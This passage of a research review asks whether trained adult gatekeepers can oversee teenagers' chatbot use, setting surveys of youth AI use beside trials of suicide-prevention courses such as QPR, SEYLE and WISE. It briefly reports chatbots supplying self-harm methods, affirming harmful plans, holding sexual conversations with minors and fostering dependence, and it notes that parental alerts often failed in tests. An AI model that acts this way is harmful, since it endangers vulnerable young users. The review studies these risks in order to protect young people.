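# Do trained adult gatekeepers work as human oversight for young people's AI use?

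## What gatekeepers do and what they would have to do for chatbot use

In suicide prevention, a gatekeeper is an adult in regular contact with young people, such as a teacher, school counselor or parent, whose role is to notice when one of them is at risk and connect that person to help. Gatekeepers do not provide treatment. Many young people with suicidal thoughts never ask for help, but some of them show signs that others can learn to recognize, so short courses teach the role to people with no clinical background.

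Companies, lawmakers and schools now look to the same adults to catch harmful conversations between young people and AI chatbots. In August 2026 OpenAI launched features for users aged 13 to 17 and promised to notify parents of dangerous chats, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *AI Companions*, a guide for educators, lists warning signs of chatbot harm and instructs educators to follow their school's own protocol to refer students who show them.

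No known trial has tested whether gatekeeper training reduces chatbot harm. Researchers have measured what trained adults do about suicide risk, but any conclusion about chatbots drawn from that work is an inference. They have also studied AI use directly, including how much adults know about it and how well alert software works.

### How many young people use chatbots

The most recent national figures for the United States are from October 2026, from a survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17 by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's media use. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), 65% of them had used AI in their free time at some point, including 77% of the teenagers. At least weekly use was reported by 47% of teenagers and 26% of 9-to-12-year-olds. More than a third of nine-year-olds had tried it,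 although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be 13. A year earlier, the Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) reported that 64% of 13-to-17-year-olds used chatbots and about three in ten used them daily. The questions were worded differently in the two surveys, so the gap between 64% and 77% is a poor measure of a year's growth.

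Estimates of how many young people turn to chatbots for comfort depend heavily on the question asked. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a later Pew report, found that 12% of teenagers had got emotional support or advice from a chatbot. The Jed Foundation (2026), a suicide-prevention nonprofit, reported that almost three in five students had used AI when they felt sad, stressed or lonely. The 5,500 students it surveyed attend schools enrolled in its own programmes, so they are not a national sample. Its question is also much broader. It would cover a 15-year-old in Texas, described in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), who was so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. No gatekeeper would need to act on his use of AI in that case.

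Still, students who used AI when in distress were more likely to report past suicidal thoughts and attempts. Kayla Anderson, who led the Jed Foundation's research, told NPR that the data cannot show whether AI use worsens mental health or whether students already in distress turn to AI more. The direction of cause matters less for the question of who notices, because in either case young people at higher risk are typing to chatbots about how they feel.

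### What the courses teach

*School-based gatekeeper training programmes in enhancing gatekeepers’ cognitions and behaviours* (Mo, Ko and Xin, 2018) defines gatekeepers as people who routinely meet many members of a community face to face. In schools, the trainees are mainly teachers, coaches and administrators. *QPR Gatekeeper Training for Suicide Prevention*, an entry in NREPP, a registry of prevention programmes, lists a wider group, including parents, friends, neighbours, caseworkers and police officers.

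QPR, the best-known course, is named for the three steps it teaches: question, persuade, refer. It lasts one to two hours; Miami University's *Question, Persuade, Refer (QPR)* describes a 90-minute version. Trainees learn common myths about suicide, the warning signs, and how to ask a person directly about suicidal thoughts, including specific phrasing. They also learn to listen, persuade the person to accept help, and refer them to it, going with them if possible. The version for schools also covers the district's protocol for suicidal students. Role-play is included only if time permits, according to SPRC's *QPR Gatekeeper Training for Suicide Prevention*, and instructors tell trainees that QPR is an emergency response by ordinary citizens, not a form of treatment.

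Longer courses train adults to do more. ASIST (Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training) takes two days, and its provider, LivingWorks, runs it only face to face, for anyone aged 16 or over. LivingWorks' *Training By Location* describes participants learning to talk with a person who is thinking about suicide, reduce the immediate risk and write a safety plan together. Unlike a QPR trainee, an ASIST trainee does part of the intervention before handing the young person on to someone else.

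Youth Mental Health First Aid is a full-day course about people aged 12 to 18 that covers much more than suicide. Its action plan has five steps: assess for risk of suicide or harm, listen without judging, give reassurance and information, encourage professional help, and encourage self-help. The topics listed in Mental Health First Aid's *Help Youth* include anxiety, eating disorders, bullying, substance use and social media, but not chatbots.

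All these courses aim at detection and referral, which are easily confused. Detection means that an adult (or a program) correctly recognises that a young person is at risk. Referral means passing that young person to a professional or a service. A referral does not guarantee care, since the young person may refuse it or the service may have no room.

### The chain from sign to help

For an adult's oversight to protect a young person, five things have to happen in order:

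1. The young person shows a sign that someone else could see.
2. An adult notices it and takes it seriously.
3. The adult asks the young person about it.
4. The adult refers the young person to a professional or service.
5. Help arrives.

Each link can fail even when the others work. A student may show no outward sign, and Mo and colleagues warn that better knowledge may not enable staff to recognise such a student. They also report that most teachers feel uncomfortable and unprepared when the subject is suicide, so an adult who has noticed something may still not ask. Suicidal adolescents often avoid the treatment others arrange for them. The school may also have little help to offer. Getting Smart's *What is the Role of School Counselors in the Age of AI?* (2025) gives a US average of about 376 students per counselor in 2023–24, against a recommended 250. In California the figure is 464.

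Because the links come one after another, their chances multiply. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this. If each link holds in eight cases out of ten, all five hold in about 33 cases out of 100. If adults notice only one sign in ten, and every other link holds nine times in ten, help reaches about 7 young people in 100. Perfecting the other four links would raise that to 10, while doubling the share of signs that adults notice would alone raise it to 13. So a course that makes adults much better at asking and referring may achieve little if they rarely notice anything to ask about.

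A young person usually has several adults around, which helps with some failures. Three adults who each have a 30% chance of noticing a sign, independently of one another, will between them notice it about two times in three. But this does nothing for the young person who shows no sign, because then all three miss it together. (There is one way round the first two links: the young person can simply tell someone. Students with suicidal thoughts are less likely than others to go to school staff.)

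### Three ways to arrange oversight

An unaided adult who notices a warning sign has to take every later step without help. Gatekeeper courses were designed for this situation, and Pennsylvania's guide for educators assumes it. The guide tells teachers to look out for students who pull away from the people close to them, drop their hobbies, become moody, get worse marks or would rather deal with AI than with people. Only the last sign involves AI. The others could come from depression, a breakup or trouble at home, so an adult who notices them has good reason to ask questions but no particular reason to suspect a chatbot.

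In the second arrangement, a program scans the conversation and alerts a parent or school counselor, which in principle covers the first two links. The adult still has to read the alert, ask the young person about it and find help. OpenAI's version reaches only parents who have connected their account to the teenager's, and in tests by the Youth AI Safety Institute, alerts often failed to arrive.

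The adult who receives an alert also has to be safe to tell. One of the Institute's invented test users was a 14-year-old girl with an abusive father, and the test messages included a warning that her dad would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. A trained parent is a good person to alert, but alerting a dangerous parent is worse than alerting nobody, however accurate the software is.

In the third arrangement, software alerts a professional or an emergency service without going through a parent or teacher. This avoids depending on a particular adult's attention, skill and goodwill, but it also loses that adult's judgement. A mother who gets a mistaken alert about her son's horror story can probably clear it up by talking to him, while the same mistake sent to an emergency service might bring a police officer to their home. Someone still has to respond to the alert, so the final step is only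 as reliable as the local service.

A chatbot reply that contains a crisis hotline number may well be useful, but it fits none of these arrangements, because no adult learns of the conversation and the young person in crisis has to make the call. Laura Erickson-Schroth, chief medical officer of The Jed Foundation, says in the foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* that chatbots often serve as "endpoints rather than pathways" to caring adults or professionals.

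### Which harmful conversations show on the outside

A harmful chatbot interaction can be any of several quite different things, and an adult's chance of noticing depends on which one it is.

Crisis disclosures, in which a teenager tells the chatbot about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, are the closest to what gatekeepers already know. The distress exists apart from the chatbot, so an adult may be able to see the familiar warning signs, though they may not be visible. The Youth AI Safety Institute wrote characters of both kinds for its tests. One is a 17-year-old who restricts her food and has felt faint after practice, which a coach might well notice. Another is a 16-year-old who has hidden a year of purging from her family by careful routine. Both told the chatbot everything within a few messages.

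Encouragement of harm is harder to see because it occurs in the chatbot's replies. If a chatbot supplies a method or agrees that a plan makes sense, the adults nearby may see that the teenager is distressed, but nothing in the teenager's behaviour would show that the chatbot had made things worse. The adults might even be glad that the teenager has found something to talk to.

A sexual conversation between a chatbot and a minor may leave no outward sign. The young person may not be distressed or feel that anything is wrong, and embarrassment is a strong reason to keep quiet. This judgement is based on the nature of such conversations, because the warning lists for educators offer little to test it against.

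Growing dependence on a chatbot is the most likely of the four to be noticed. Teachers have begun to raise it themselves, according to Brookings' *5 lessons from teachers on the risks of anthropomorphic AI* (2026). CAHELP's *AI, Children, Youth, and Mental Health* gives schools some fairly specific signs, such as excessive trust in a chatbot's advice, or talk that suggests the student sees AI as a main confidant. But dependence builds slowly, and an adult watching from across a room can't tell whether a student is confiding in a chatbot or doing homework.

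### What carries over from suicide prevention

Distress is often hidden, especially from the adults who are supposed to see it, and this seems the safest finding to carry over to chatbot use. If anything, hidden distress may be more common among young people who use chatbots. The Jed Foundation's *AI Can Be a Bridge to Care* reports a national survey of more than 1,300 people aged 13 to 24. It found that 12% had used generative AI for their mental health, and 65% of those users said one reason was that they had no one they trusted to confide in. Use was two to three times as likely among those whose caregivers had not supported them when they asked for help, or who had not known that professional help was possible. A programme that relies on parents to notice distress will do worst for these young people.

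Asking students about suicide and referring them for help would probably also be difficult when the concern arises from chatbot use. An adult who finds it hard to raise the subject with a student will not find it easier because the student first mentioned it to a chatbot.

Other parts of gatekeeping do not transfer to chatbot use. A gatekeeper cannot detect suicidal thoughts that a student keeps private. But if the student types them into a chatbot, the company has a written record on its servers that software can read within seconds. The company may therefore be able to detect the risk when no adult in the student's life can. Gatekeeper training was developed without such records, so trials of it cannot settle how to divide the work between adults and software.

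Many chatbot harms are also not suicidal crises. The central skill in QPR is asking about suicide, and a 13-year-old in a sexual roleplay with a chatbot could truthfully answer no. A teacher can refer a suicidal student to a crisis line, but has no equally clear place to refer that child, or a student who now prefers a chatbot to friends. Suicide prevention aims to get the young person into care, which doesn't change the product. If a chatbot has been encouraging the harm, the young person can still use it after seeing a counselor.

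So results from suicide prevention are a better guide to crisis disclosures than to other problems with chatbot use. They may also overstate how well an unaided adult would do, since gatekeepers in those trials were looking for signs that researchers had studied for years. Dependence could be an exception, because phone use is visible and a parent may find it easier to ask "what do you talk to it about?" than to ask about suicide. A course could add that question in a few minutes, but nobody has yet measured whether it would help.

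## Trials that measured what trained school staff do

*Asking is Caring* (Stuber, Hullenaar and colleagues, 2025) reports that 39 US states mandate some form of suicide prevention training for school staff. Most studies of such courses survey staff before and after the session about their knowledge and confidence. Fewer measure whether staff then talk to more students about suicide or refer more of them. For oversight, what staff do matters more than how they feel, because added confidence doesn't protect students unless staff act differently.

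### A randomised trial of QPR in Georgia

In January 2004, 32 middle and high schools in Cobb County, Georgia, began a trial of QPR. Wyman, Brown and colleagues described the design and early results in 2006 slides titled *How Do School Staff Benefit from Gatekeeper Training in Suicide Prevention?* and published the trial in 2008.

The district was a favourable place to try it because teachers could refer students to a system that already worked. The district had a suicide prevention plan dating from 1987, a crisis protocol for all its schools, and local providers who could evaluate a student quickly.

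The researchers grouped the schools by level and by how many crisis referrals each had made the year before, then randomly chose half to train first. The other half waited more than a year and served as the comparison. In this wait-list design, every school eventually gets the course, and anything that affects the whole district in the meantime, such as a widely reported death, affects both groups alike.

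All adults in a school were meant to take the 90-minute course, and 76% of staff in the early schools did. The researchers followed a random sample of 342 staff, of whom 60% were teachers and the rest were support staff, administrators, and health or social service workers. They drew the sample before they assigned the schools, so the results don't depend on which staff volunteered. They followed up an average of one year after training.

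### Two theories of how training works

Wyman and colleagues used the trial to compare two theories. In the first, the surveillance model, students at risk already show warning signs, and adults miss them because they do not know what to look for. Adults who learn the signs should then find more of these students, so a school should train as many adults as it can. The researchers estimated that any one staff member has a 0.03% chance of identifying a suicidal student, and that raising this to 3% would multiply detection in a typical school by 60. Some adults do lack this knowledge. In *Teachers as Gatekeepers in Adolescent Suicide Prevention*, a study of what makes teachers feel able to act as gatekeepers, only 58% of participants recognised self-harm as a risk factor for suicide.

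In the communication model (which the slides call "engagement"), adults need to talk with students to recognize distress, because many students don't show it and the signs that do show, such as falling marks or irritability, have many other causes. Training should therefore mainly help adults whom students already confide in. In the researchers' survey, only 18% of students who had attempted suicide said they would talk to a counselor if life overwhelmed them, compared with 38% of the others.

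The surveillance model predicts that trained staff of all kinds will start asking more students about suicide, while the communication model predicts that the increase will come mostly from staff who were already having such conversations. The trial could test this because the sampled staff had reported before training how often they asked students about distress and about suicide.

### What had changed a year later

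The results are effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between the trained and untrained groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person scores above about 89% of untrained people when the effect size is 1.2, and above about 58% when it is 0.2.

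After QPR training, staff felt much more capable as gatekeepers, and their perceived knowledge of suicide rose much more than their tested knowledge. The NREPP registry's entry on QPR reports an effect of 1.22 for how capable staff felt in the role, 1.32 for how much they thought they knew about suicide, and 0.41 for their scores on a test of that knowledge.

Staff behaviour changed much less. According to the slides, the effect was 0.23 both on asking students about suicide and on other gatekeeper behaviours, such as making an immediate referral. Training had no effect on how many students staff asked about distress, or on whether students came to them with problems. *Enhancing Teacher Gatekeeper Skills for Suicide* (Chen, Qu and colleagues, 2024), a later literature review, lists this trial among those that found no significant difference in behaviour.

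The gain was spread less evenly than the 0.23 figure suggests. More than three quarters of staff did not report asking any student about suicide at any point in the study, and on this measure 87% did not benefit from training. The gain came mostly from people who had already been asking students about suicide or distress. Teachers who were already close to students began to ask more, while support staff changed their attitudes but not their behaviour. Administrators were an exception and asked more after training.

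A year later, staff who had learned the most, or whose attitudes had shifted the most, were no more likely than others to report referring a student. Staff who did refer students tended to be those who asked about distress and whom students already approached.

All this fits the communication model much better than the surveillance model, but I would not call the matter settled by one trial's subgroups, since 13% of 342 people is about 45 at most. Opportunity may also explain part of the pattern. Staff who talk with students about distress have more occasions to use what they learned, while a bus driver who never meets a suicidal student has nobody to ask, however good the course was. Both explanations have similar implications for whom a school trains. Wyman and colleagues suggested a basic course for everyone and a deeper one for the adults most likely to talk with suicidal students.

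If the same pattern holds for chatbot use, a course on the warning signs of chatbot harm would probably be most useful to adults whom young people already talk to, and least helpful to students who confide in a chatbot because they have no such adult.

### Class teachers in China

The most encouraging result on behaviour comes from a trial in Yunfu, a relatively poor city in Guangdong province. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 84 schools to the Life Gatekeeper Training Program or a waiting list, and followed about 4,100 class teachers for a year. Specialists first taught the eight-session course online to two or three mental health teachers from each school, who then taught it face to face to their colleagues. Teachers practised in groups of three, taking turns as the gatekeeper, the student at risk and an observer.

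Over the following 12 months, trained teachers reported identifying 2,096 students at risk of suicide, and teachers on the waiting list reported 1,335. The groups were nearly equal in size, so that is about one student per trained teacher, against roughly two for every three untrained teachers. The trained group also scored higher on what they did next:

| Action after identifying a student | Trained teachers | Waiting list |
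|---|---|---|
| Talked to the student | 37% | 22% |
| Talked to the student's caregivers | 37% | 22% |
| Referred the student to professional help | 20% | 12% |

These percentages could be shares of students or averages of teachers' scores. In their results, Chen and colleagues describe them as shares of the identified students. But their methods section describes a percentage score for each teacher, calculated by dividing the number of students the teacher acted on by the number the teacher identified. A statistical test then compares the two groups' average scores. The average score can differ a lot from the share of students. If one teacher identifies a single student and talks to that student, while another identifies nine and talks to none, the average score is 50%, but the teachers have talked to only one of the ten students.

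The average seems to include teachers who identified nobody, with scores of zero. For scores that are mostly either 0 or 100%, a 15-point gap would give a test statistic as large as the reported one (10.8) only with about 1,900 scores in each group, which is close to the number of teachers who stayed in the trial. If so, part of the gap in the table exists because more of the trained teachers identified anyone at all, and 37% can't be multiplied by 2,096 to get a number of students.

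If the percentages are shares of students, teachers did not talk to most of the students they thought were at risk, even after eight sessions of the course. If the percentages include the zeros, the table understates how well teachers followed up and overstates how much the course improved their follow-up.

Either way, trained teachers reported doing more. Two differences may explain the contrast with Georgia. The course was much longer and included a lot of practice, and its trainees had a different job. A Chinese head teacher is responsible for one class, manages its daily life, oversees the students' mental health and is expected to know each of them well. On the communication model, these are the adults who should benefit from training. A US high school teacher who sees 150 students for an hour a day is much less likely to benefit, and so is a parent whose child has stopped talking to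 them.

### Counting identifications without checking them

Chen and colleagues counted the students whom teachers believed to be at risk. Nobody assessed those students to see whether the teachers were right, or measured how many at-risk students the teachers had missed. The increase from 1,335 to 2,096 could mean that teachers became better at recognising risk or more inclined to suspect it.

Suppose a school has 1,000 students, 100 of them at risk, and teachers identify 64 students before training and 100 afterwards, which is about the increase in Yunfu. Sensitivity is the share of the 100 at-risk students whom teachers identify. Positive predictive value is the share of identified students who are at risk.

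| | Identified | At risk | Not at risk | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64 | 20 | 44 | 20% | 31% |
| After, if teachers judge better | 100 | 56 | 44 | 56% | 56% |
| After, if teachers only suspect more | 100 | 22 | 78 | 22% | 22% |

The trial's count would be the same in the last two rows. In one, teachers find 36 more students who need help. In the other, they find two more who need help and 34 who don't. A needless conversation with a teacher may do no harm and might even help, but each needless referral takes an hour that a counselor could have given to someone else.

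Yunfu probably falls somewhere between these cases. The Georgia researchers had planned to check how accurately staff detected risk. The trial's registry entry, as MedPath reproduces it, lists referral rates and the results of mental health evaluations among the main outcomes for this purpose. The behavioural results they presented in 2006, however, are based on staff's reports about themselves.

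### Staff reports and student reports

Nearly all this research relies on self-report, which is a weakness. Teachers who have just spent several hours learning that good teachers ask about suicide have a reason to remember asking, and perhaps to describe an ordinary chat about exam stress as a conversation with a student in need. In Yunfu, the teachers knew which group they were in, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a wish to give the approved answer may have influenced the teachers' reports.

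*Evaluation of a Suicide Prevention Program* (Bockhoff, Ellermeier and Bruder, 2022) reports on a small German study that surveyed both staff and students. It compared a 12-hour course for staff based on QPR, a four-hour workshop for students, both, and neither, across 12 schools. Three months later, about 40% of the trained staff said they had recently talked with a student in need, compared with two of 19 staff where nobody had been trained and none of 22 where only students had attended a workshop. But students in the schools with trained staff were no more likely than other students to say they had turned to school staff for help.

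Both can be true if staff started more conversations themselves, with students who would never have come to them, and that would be a real success. Staff may also have overstated what they did. The study is too weak to tell, because the researchers assigned schools in the order they signed up instead of at random, the pandemic interrupted the work, and 13 of the 22 staff in the student-workshop group did not answer the question about conversations.

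### What the pooled results add

*The Effects of Suicide Prevention Gatekeeper Training on Behavioral Intention* (Spafford et al., 2024) combined 43 studies with 21,720 adult participants. People's intention to step in if someone seemed suicidal was 1.03 higher right after training than before it, and still 0.78 higher at a short-term follow-up. The gains in what people did were smaller, at 0.33 in the short term and 0.22 in the long term.

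These figures look like the ones from Georgia but measure something different. They compare trainees before and after the course, in standard deviations, without subtracting any change among people who took no course. In the German study, self-rated counseling skills improved in every group, including staff who received no training, although they improved more with training. So 0.33 may well overstate the effect of the training, and Spafford and colleagues warn that the low quality of the underlying studies limits what anyone can conclude.

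The gap between intention and behaviour seems more reliable than either number because it also appears in other work. Mo and colleagues concluded that school courses improve knowledge, skills and confidence, but the evidence on behaviour is mixed. In *Effects of gatekeeper trainings from the Austrian national suicide prevention program*, gains in knowledge and confidence lasted, but increases in self-reported behaviour were small.

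Good trials are scarce. Six systematic reviews, covering schools and other settings, included 61 separate studies, only ten of them randomised. One review, by Torok and colleagues in 2019, found that referrals rose after training among school counselors but not among teachers. The communication model would predict roughly this result, since a counselor's job is to talk with students in trouble.

Liu et al. (2025), a meta-analysis of randomised trials, found a moderate effect on knowledge and confidence. This effect is much smaller than the very large gains in Georgia, and is probably a more reliable guide to what a typical course achieves.

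### How quickly the effects fade

Liu et al. also found that the benefits shrink with time. In the Yunfu trial, Chen and colleagues tracked this decline by measuring the same teachers three times after the course. The figures below are effect sizes relative to the waiting-list group, and for stigma a negative number is an improvement.

| Outcome | Right after training | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
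| Knowledge about suicide | 1.05 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Feeling competent to step in | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Willingness to step in | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Stigma towards suicidal people | −0.85 | −0.49 | −0.34 |

About half of the effect disappeared within six months, and the rest declined slowly. The effect remaining after a year is still worthwhile, but a district that judges its course by a questionnaire given the same day will think the course is about twice as effective as it is.

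Skills may fade faster than confidence. The NREPP entry also describes a trial by Cross and colleagues in which school staff and parents talked for five to ten minutes with an actor playing a distressed young person. A rater scored recordings of these conversations for whether the participants listened, asked directly about suicide and made a suitable referral. This measure avoids self-report, but a staged conversation is easier than a real one in at least one respect, because the participant knows that something is wrong. People who had rehearsed with role-play during the course scored higher than people who had not. Within three months, both groups had become worse at asking about suicide and at referring, but they had kept their knowledge and confidence.

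A refresher is the obvious remedy, but only five of the 61 studies in those reviews included one, and only two reported whether it helped. In Georgia, about half of the trained staff took a 30-minute refresher some months after the course, and it made no difference to the outcomes. An Australian programme for people who serve Indigenous communities held follow-up forums and reported a medium to large benefit. Chen and colleagues recommend a refresher after six months, but by their own figures most of the loss has happened by then. An earlier session with more practice seems more likely to help, though that is a guess.

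### Training by computer

An online course can reach far more adults than a workshop, so it is the most likely format for future training on chatbots. In the Netherlands, the suicide prevention foundation 113 offers a free one-hour course based on QPR for adults who deal with people aged about 12 to 25. Von Spreckelsen, Waslam and colleagues (2026), in *A mixed-methods evaluation of a large-scale online gatekeeper training*, studied 9,182 people who took it. Most were professionals, and about half of those worked in health care. Among the professionals, average self-rated knowledge rose from 11.6 to 16.1 on a scale from 4 to 20, and confidence also rose strongly.

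Three months later, 913 people answered the follow-up survey. About 40% of them had talked with a young person who was having suicidal thoughts, and 27% had helped one find support. Their knowledge and confidence at the end of the course did not predict whether they did either, but people who had taken another course since then had about 1.8 times the odds of having had such a conversation.

People who are worried about a particular young person have a reason both to talk to them and to seek more training, so this result does not prove that a second course works. The survey also grouped people who had seen no suicidal young person with people who had seen one and said nothing. It had no comparison group and no measure of behaviour before the course, and nine in ten participants had dropped out by the follow-up. The finding about confidence is harder to dismiss because it agrees with what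 happened to referrals in Georgia.

Participants' accounts cover the later steps, where a parental alert would also have to succeed. Of the 239 who described their experiences, 13% had met resistance from the young person, for instance to telling the parents. One wrote about a student who refused to let her parents know. The gatekeeper let her choose between telling her parents and telling her family doctor, and she chose the doctor. An automatic message to a parent would have taken that choice away. Others had persuaded someone to accept help and then run into long waiting lists.

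Chakouch, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The Web-Based Recognise and Respond Gatekeeper Training Program*, randomly assigned 524 Australian adults to a new local course or to the online version of QPR. On a confidence scale from 6 to 30, both groups rose from between 20 and 21 to about 25 and kept that gain for three months. The researchers had decided in advance to count the new course as no worse than QPR if it scored less than five points below it. That margin was larger than the immediate gain from either course, but it hardly affected the result because the groups differed by only about half a point after training. The trial cannot show whether either course changes what people do, because it measured confidence, attitudes and knowledge, and everyone in it received training.

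### Parents

Chatbot companies propose to alert parents, who are the least studied gatekeepers. Stuber and colleagues cite a review of gatekeeper training in which only three of 17 studies concerned parents and caregivers. In their own pilot, in two school districts in Washington state, parents taught other parents in sessions of about 90 minutes that covered warning signs, listening, asking directly about suicide, and locking away medicines and guns. In the weeks afterwards, the parents felt more confident, said they listened with more empathy, and were more likely to have a crisis line saved in their phones. Only 29% reported storing medicines securely, although the course had asked them to plan such steps for their homes. The pilot had no control group, so some of the improvement might have happened without the training.

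Attendance may be the bigger obstacle. About 220 parents, from districts with some 15,000 students in total, attended the 13 sessions. If a chatbot company sent alerts to families in districts like these, nearly all the parents who opened one would not have taken the programme's training.

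## Trials and population studies that measured effects on young people

Training staff is only worthwhile if it makes students safer, and staff cannot report whether it does. Researchers have to ask the students or count suicide attempts and deaths, and few have done either. Von Spreckelsen and colleagues, for example, did not survey any of the young people their Dutch trainees talked to.

### The SEYLE trial

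The main randomised test of whether QPR prevents suicide attempts among school pupils is SEYLE (Saving and Empowering Young Lives in Europe), which Danuta Wasserman and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in 2015. It enrolled 11,110 pupils, with a median age of 15, at 168 schools in ten European countries.

The researchers randomly assigned each school to one of four groups. In the first, teachers and other staff took QPR. In the second, pupils took Youth Aware of Mental Health (YAM), about five hours of role-play and discussion about stress, depression and suicide. In the third, mental health professionals screened pupils by questionnaire and invited those with worrying answers to an interview. In the fourth, the comparison group, schools got only educational posters. Pupils reported their own suicide attempts, so the result doesn't depend on what trained staff said about themselves.

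After three months the groups did not differ, as *Addressing Suicide and Mental Health Through Universal Childhood Intervention* notes in its review of earlier trials. After 12 months the results were as follows, each relative to the comparison schools:

| Programme | Who was trained or screened | Odds ratio for a new suicide attempt | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| QPR | School staff | 0.70 | 0.39 to 1.25 |
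| YAM | Pupils | 0.45 | 0.24 to 0.85 |
| Professional screening | Pupils | 0.65 | 0.36 to 1.18 |

The odds of an attempt are the number of pupils who made one divided by the number who did not. An odds ratio of 0.70 means the odds were 30% lower in the QPR schools than in the comparison schools. When attempts are rare, this is almost the same as pupils being 30% less likely to make one.

The confidence interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers ran the same trial many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. For QPR, the interval runs from a 61% reduction in the odds to a 25% increase. This range includes an odds ratio of 1, which means no difference, so by convention the result is "not significant". The interval for YAM lies entirely below 1.

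These intervals are wide because attempts were rare. In the comparison schools, 34 pupils (1.5%) reported a new attempt, compared with 14 (0.7%) in the YAM schools. At the comparison schools' rate, the estimate for QPR amounts to four or five fewer attempts a year per 1,000 pupils, but the true figure could be anything from nine fewer to four more.

### What a result that is not significant means

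The trial supports the conclusion that YAM works, but it can't rule out a benefit from QPR. The researchers planned the trial to be large enough to detect a halving of attempts, so a smaller benefit could easily go undetected.

By a rough calculation from the width of the QPR interval, the trial would have had only about a one in five chance of finding a significant result if training staff really cut suicide attempts by 30%. To have the usual 80% chance, the researchers would have needed more than five times as many pupils. This is a serious limitation, because a school district would presumably welcome a 30% reduction from a 90-minute course.

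The trial doesn't clearly show that YAM works better than QPR either. Dividing one odds ratio by the other gives 0.64 in YAM's favour, but the interval around that figure runs from about 0.3 to well above 1. The difference could therefore be chance, even though only one of the two results was significant.

YAM is still the better choice on this evidence. A later trial in 22 schools found that Sources of Strength, a programme that works through students' own social networks, also reduced self-reported suicide attempts over 18 months, although an earlier test had found no significant effect. *The Youth Aware of Mental Health program in Australian Secondary Schools* reports encouraging changes in suicidal thoughts and depression, but the study had no control group. Programmes like these don't depend on an adult noticing a problem first. That could also be an advantage with chatbots, since the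 student is often the only person who knows what the chatbot wrote, but this is an inference from suicide prevention research.

### The pupils whom the analysis left out

The main SEYLE analysis excluded pupils who had ever attempted suicide and pupils who had severe suicidal thoughts in the two weeks before the trial began. This makes sense for a study of new cases, but it makes the analysis a poor test of detection, because these are the pupils a trained teacher is most supposed to find.

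A teacher who takes QPR might ask a girl who attempted suicide the previous spring how she is and bring her to a counselor. That may prevent a second attempt, but it cannot affect the result in the table, which excludes her. The result can show a benefit from QPR only among pupils who become suicidal later and whom staff reach before a first attempt. The exclusion leaves out much less of YAM's possible benefit because YAM aims to change how all pupils cope and seek help.

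The estimate of 0.70 may understate how much trained staff can help pupils already in danger, or it may be about right, since staff might have overlooked those pupils as well. The trial cannot show which is true.

### Mental Health First Aid for teachers

Trials of Mental Health First Aid have a broader scope than SEYLE because the course covers more than suicide. Jorm, Kitchener and colleagues (2010), in *Mental health first aid training for high school teachers*, compared seven South Australian schools that received a shortened version of the youth course with seven on a waiting list. All available staff could attend one day of training, and those responsible for student welfare could attend a second. The researchers also surveyed 1,633 students, most of them 13 or 14, before the training and six months after it.

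At follow-up, 25% of students at the trained schools said their teachers had given them information about mental health in the past month, compared with 13% at the other schools. But they were no more likely to say they had talked with a member of staff about a problem of their own. Only 7% at the trained schools and 4% at the others said they had, slightly more than before in both groups.

Jorm and colleagues report no effect on students' mental health. The share of students scoring in the abnormal range on a standard questionnaire rose from 9.1% to 9.6% at the trained schools and from 7.0% to 10.3% at the comparison schools. The odds ratio for an abnormal score was 0.51, with an interval from 0.25 to 1.05, which only just includes 1. This apparent benefit comes mainly from the comparison schools having started lower, since the two groups ended up almost level.

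*Mental health training programmes for non-mental health trained professionals*, a systematic review, describes a similar trial in which training resident advisors, the staff or older students who look after university housing, did not increase students' use of mental health services. Pooling the school and campus trials gives an improvement in recipients' mental health of 0.14 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.33, so there could be a small benefit or none.

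### WISE

The WISE (Wellbeing in Secondary Education) trial followed students for longer. Kidger, Turner and colleagues (2021), in *An intervention to improve teacher well-being support and training to support students*, randomly assigned 25 secondary schools in England and Wales, 12 of them to the programme. The programme mainly aimed to improve teachers' wellbeing, in the hope that this would also help them support students better. An earlier pilot in six schools, *A pilot cluster randomised controlled trial of a support and training intervention*, found the training workable and reported gains in staff knowledge and confidence.

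Two years later, neither teachers nor students were better off. Students' wellbeing was 0.35 points lower in the programme schools than in the others on a 14-to-70 scale (interval −1.35 to 0.66). Their difficulties score was 0.27 points higher on a 0-to-40 scale (interval −0.18 to 0.73).

These intervals are narrow, so the result is much more informative than SEYLE's result for QPR. Even at the favourable end of each interval, the average student would have gained less than a tenth of a standard deviation. WISE therefore comes close to showing that the programme, as schools delivered it, had no worthwhile effect on the average student.

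A benefit to a few students may still not show up in the average. If the programme had raised the wellbeing of five students in every 100 by half a standard deviation, the average would have risen by only 0.025 standard deviations, too little for even this trial to detect. Gatekeepers are supposed to help a small minority, so a survey of everybody's wellbeing is an insensitive measure of their work. WISE did not report suicide attempts.

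Most staff also received little training. Only 8% took the course on supporting students, or about five people in a school with 60 teachers. Another 8% trained to support their colleagues, and the rest were offered a one-hour session. *Delivery of a Mental Health First Aid training package*, a study of how the schools carried out the programme, found that trainers followed the course fairly closely but that the support service for staff had limited reach.

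The programme was meant to strengthen relationships between students and teachers, but they did not improve. The share of students who said that students and teachers generally got on well fell from 76% to 68% in the programme schools, while it stayed at 71% to 72% in the others. The fall could be due to chance, since many comparisons were made. But if training works through adults whom students already trust, as the communication model holds, a course that does not improve relationships can be expected to have little effect. Before the trial, about 14% of students said they had wanted a teacher's help at least once a term but felt unable to ask.

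### A trial with parents

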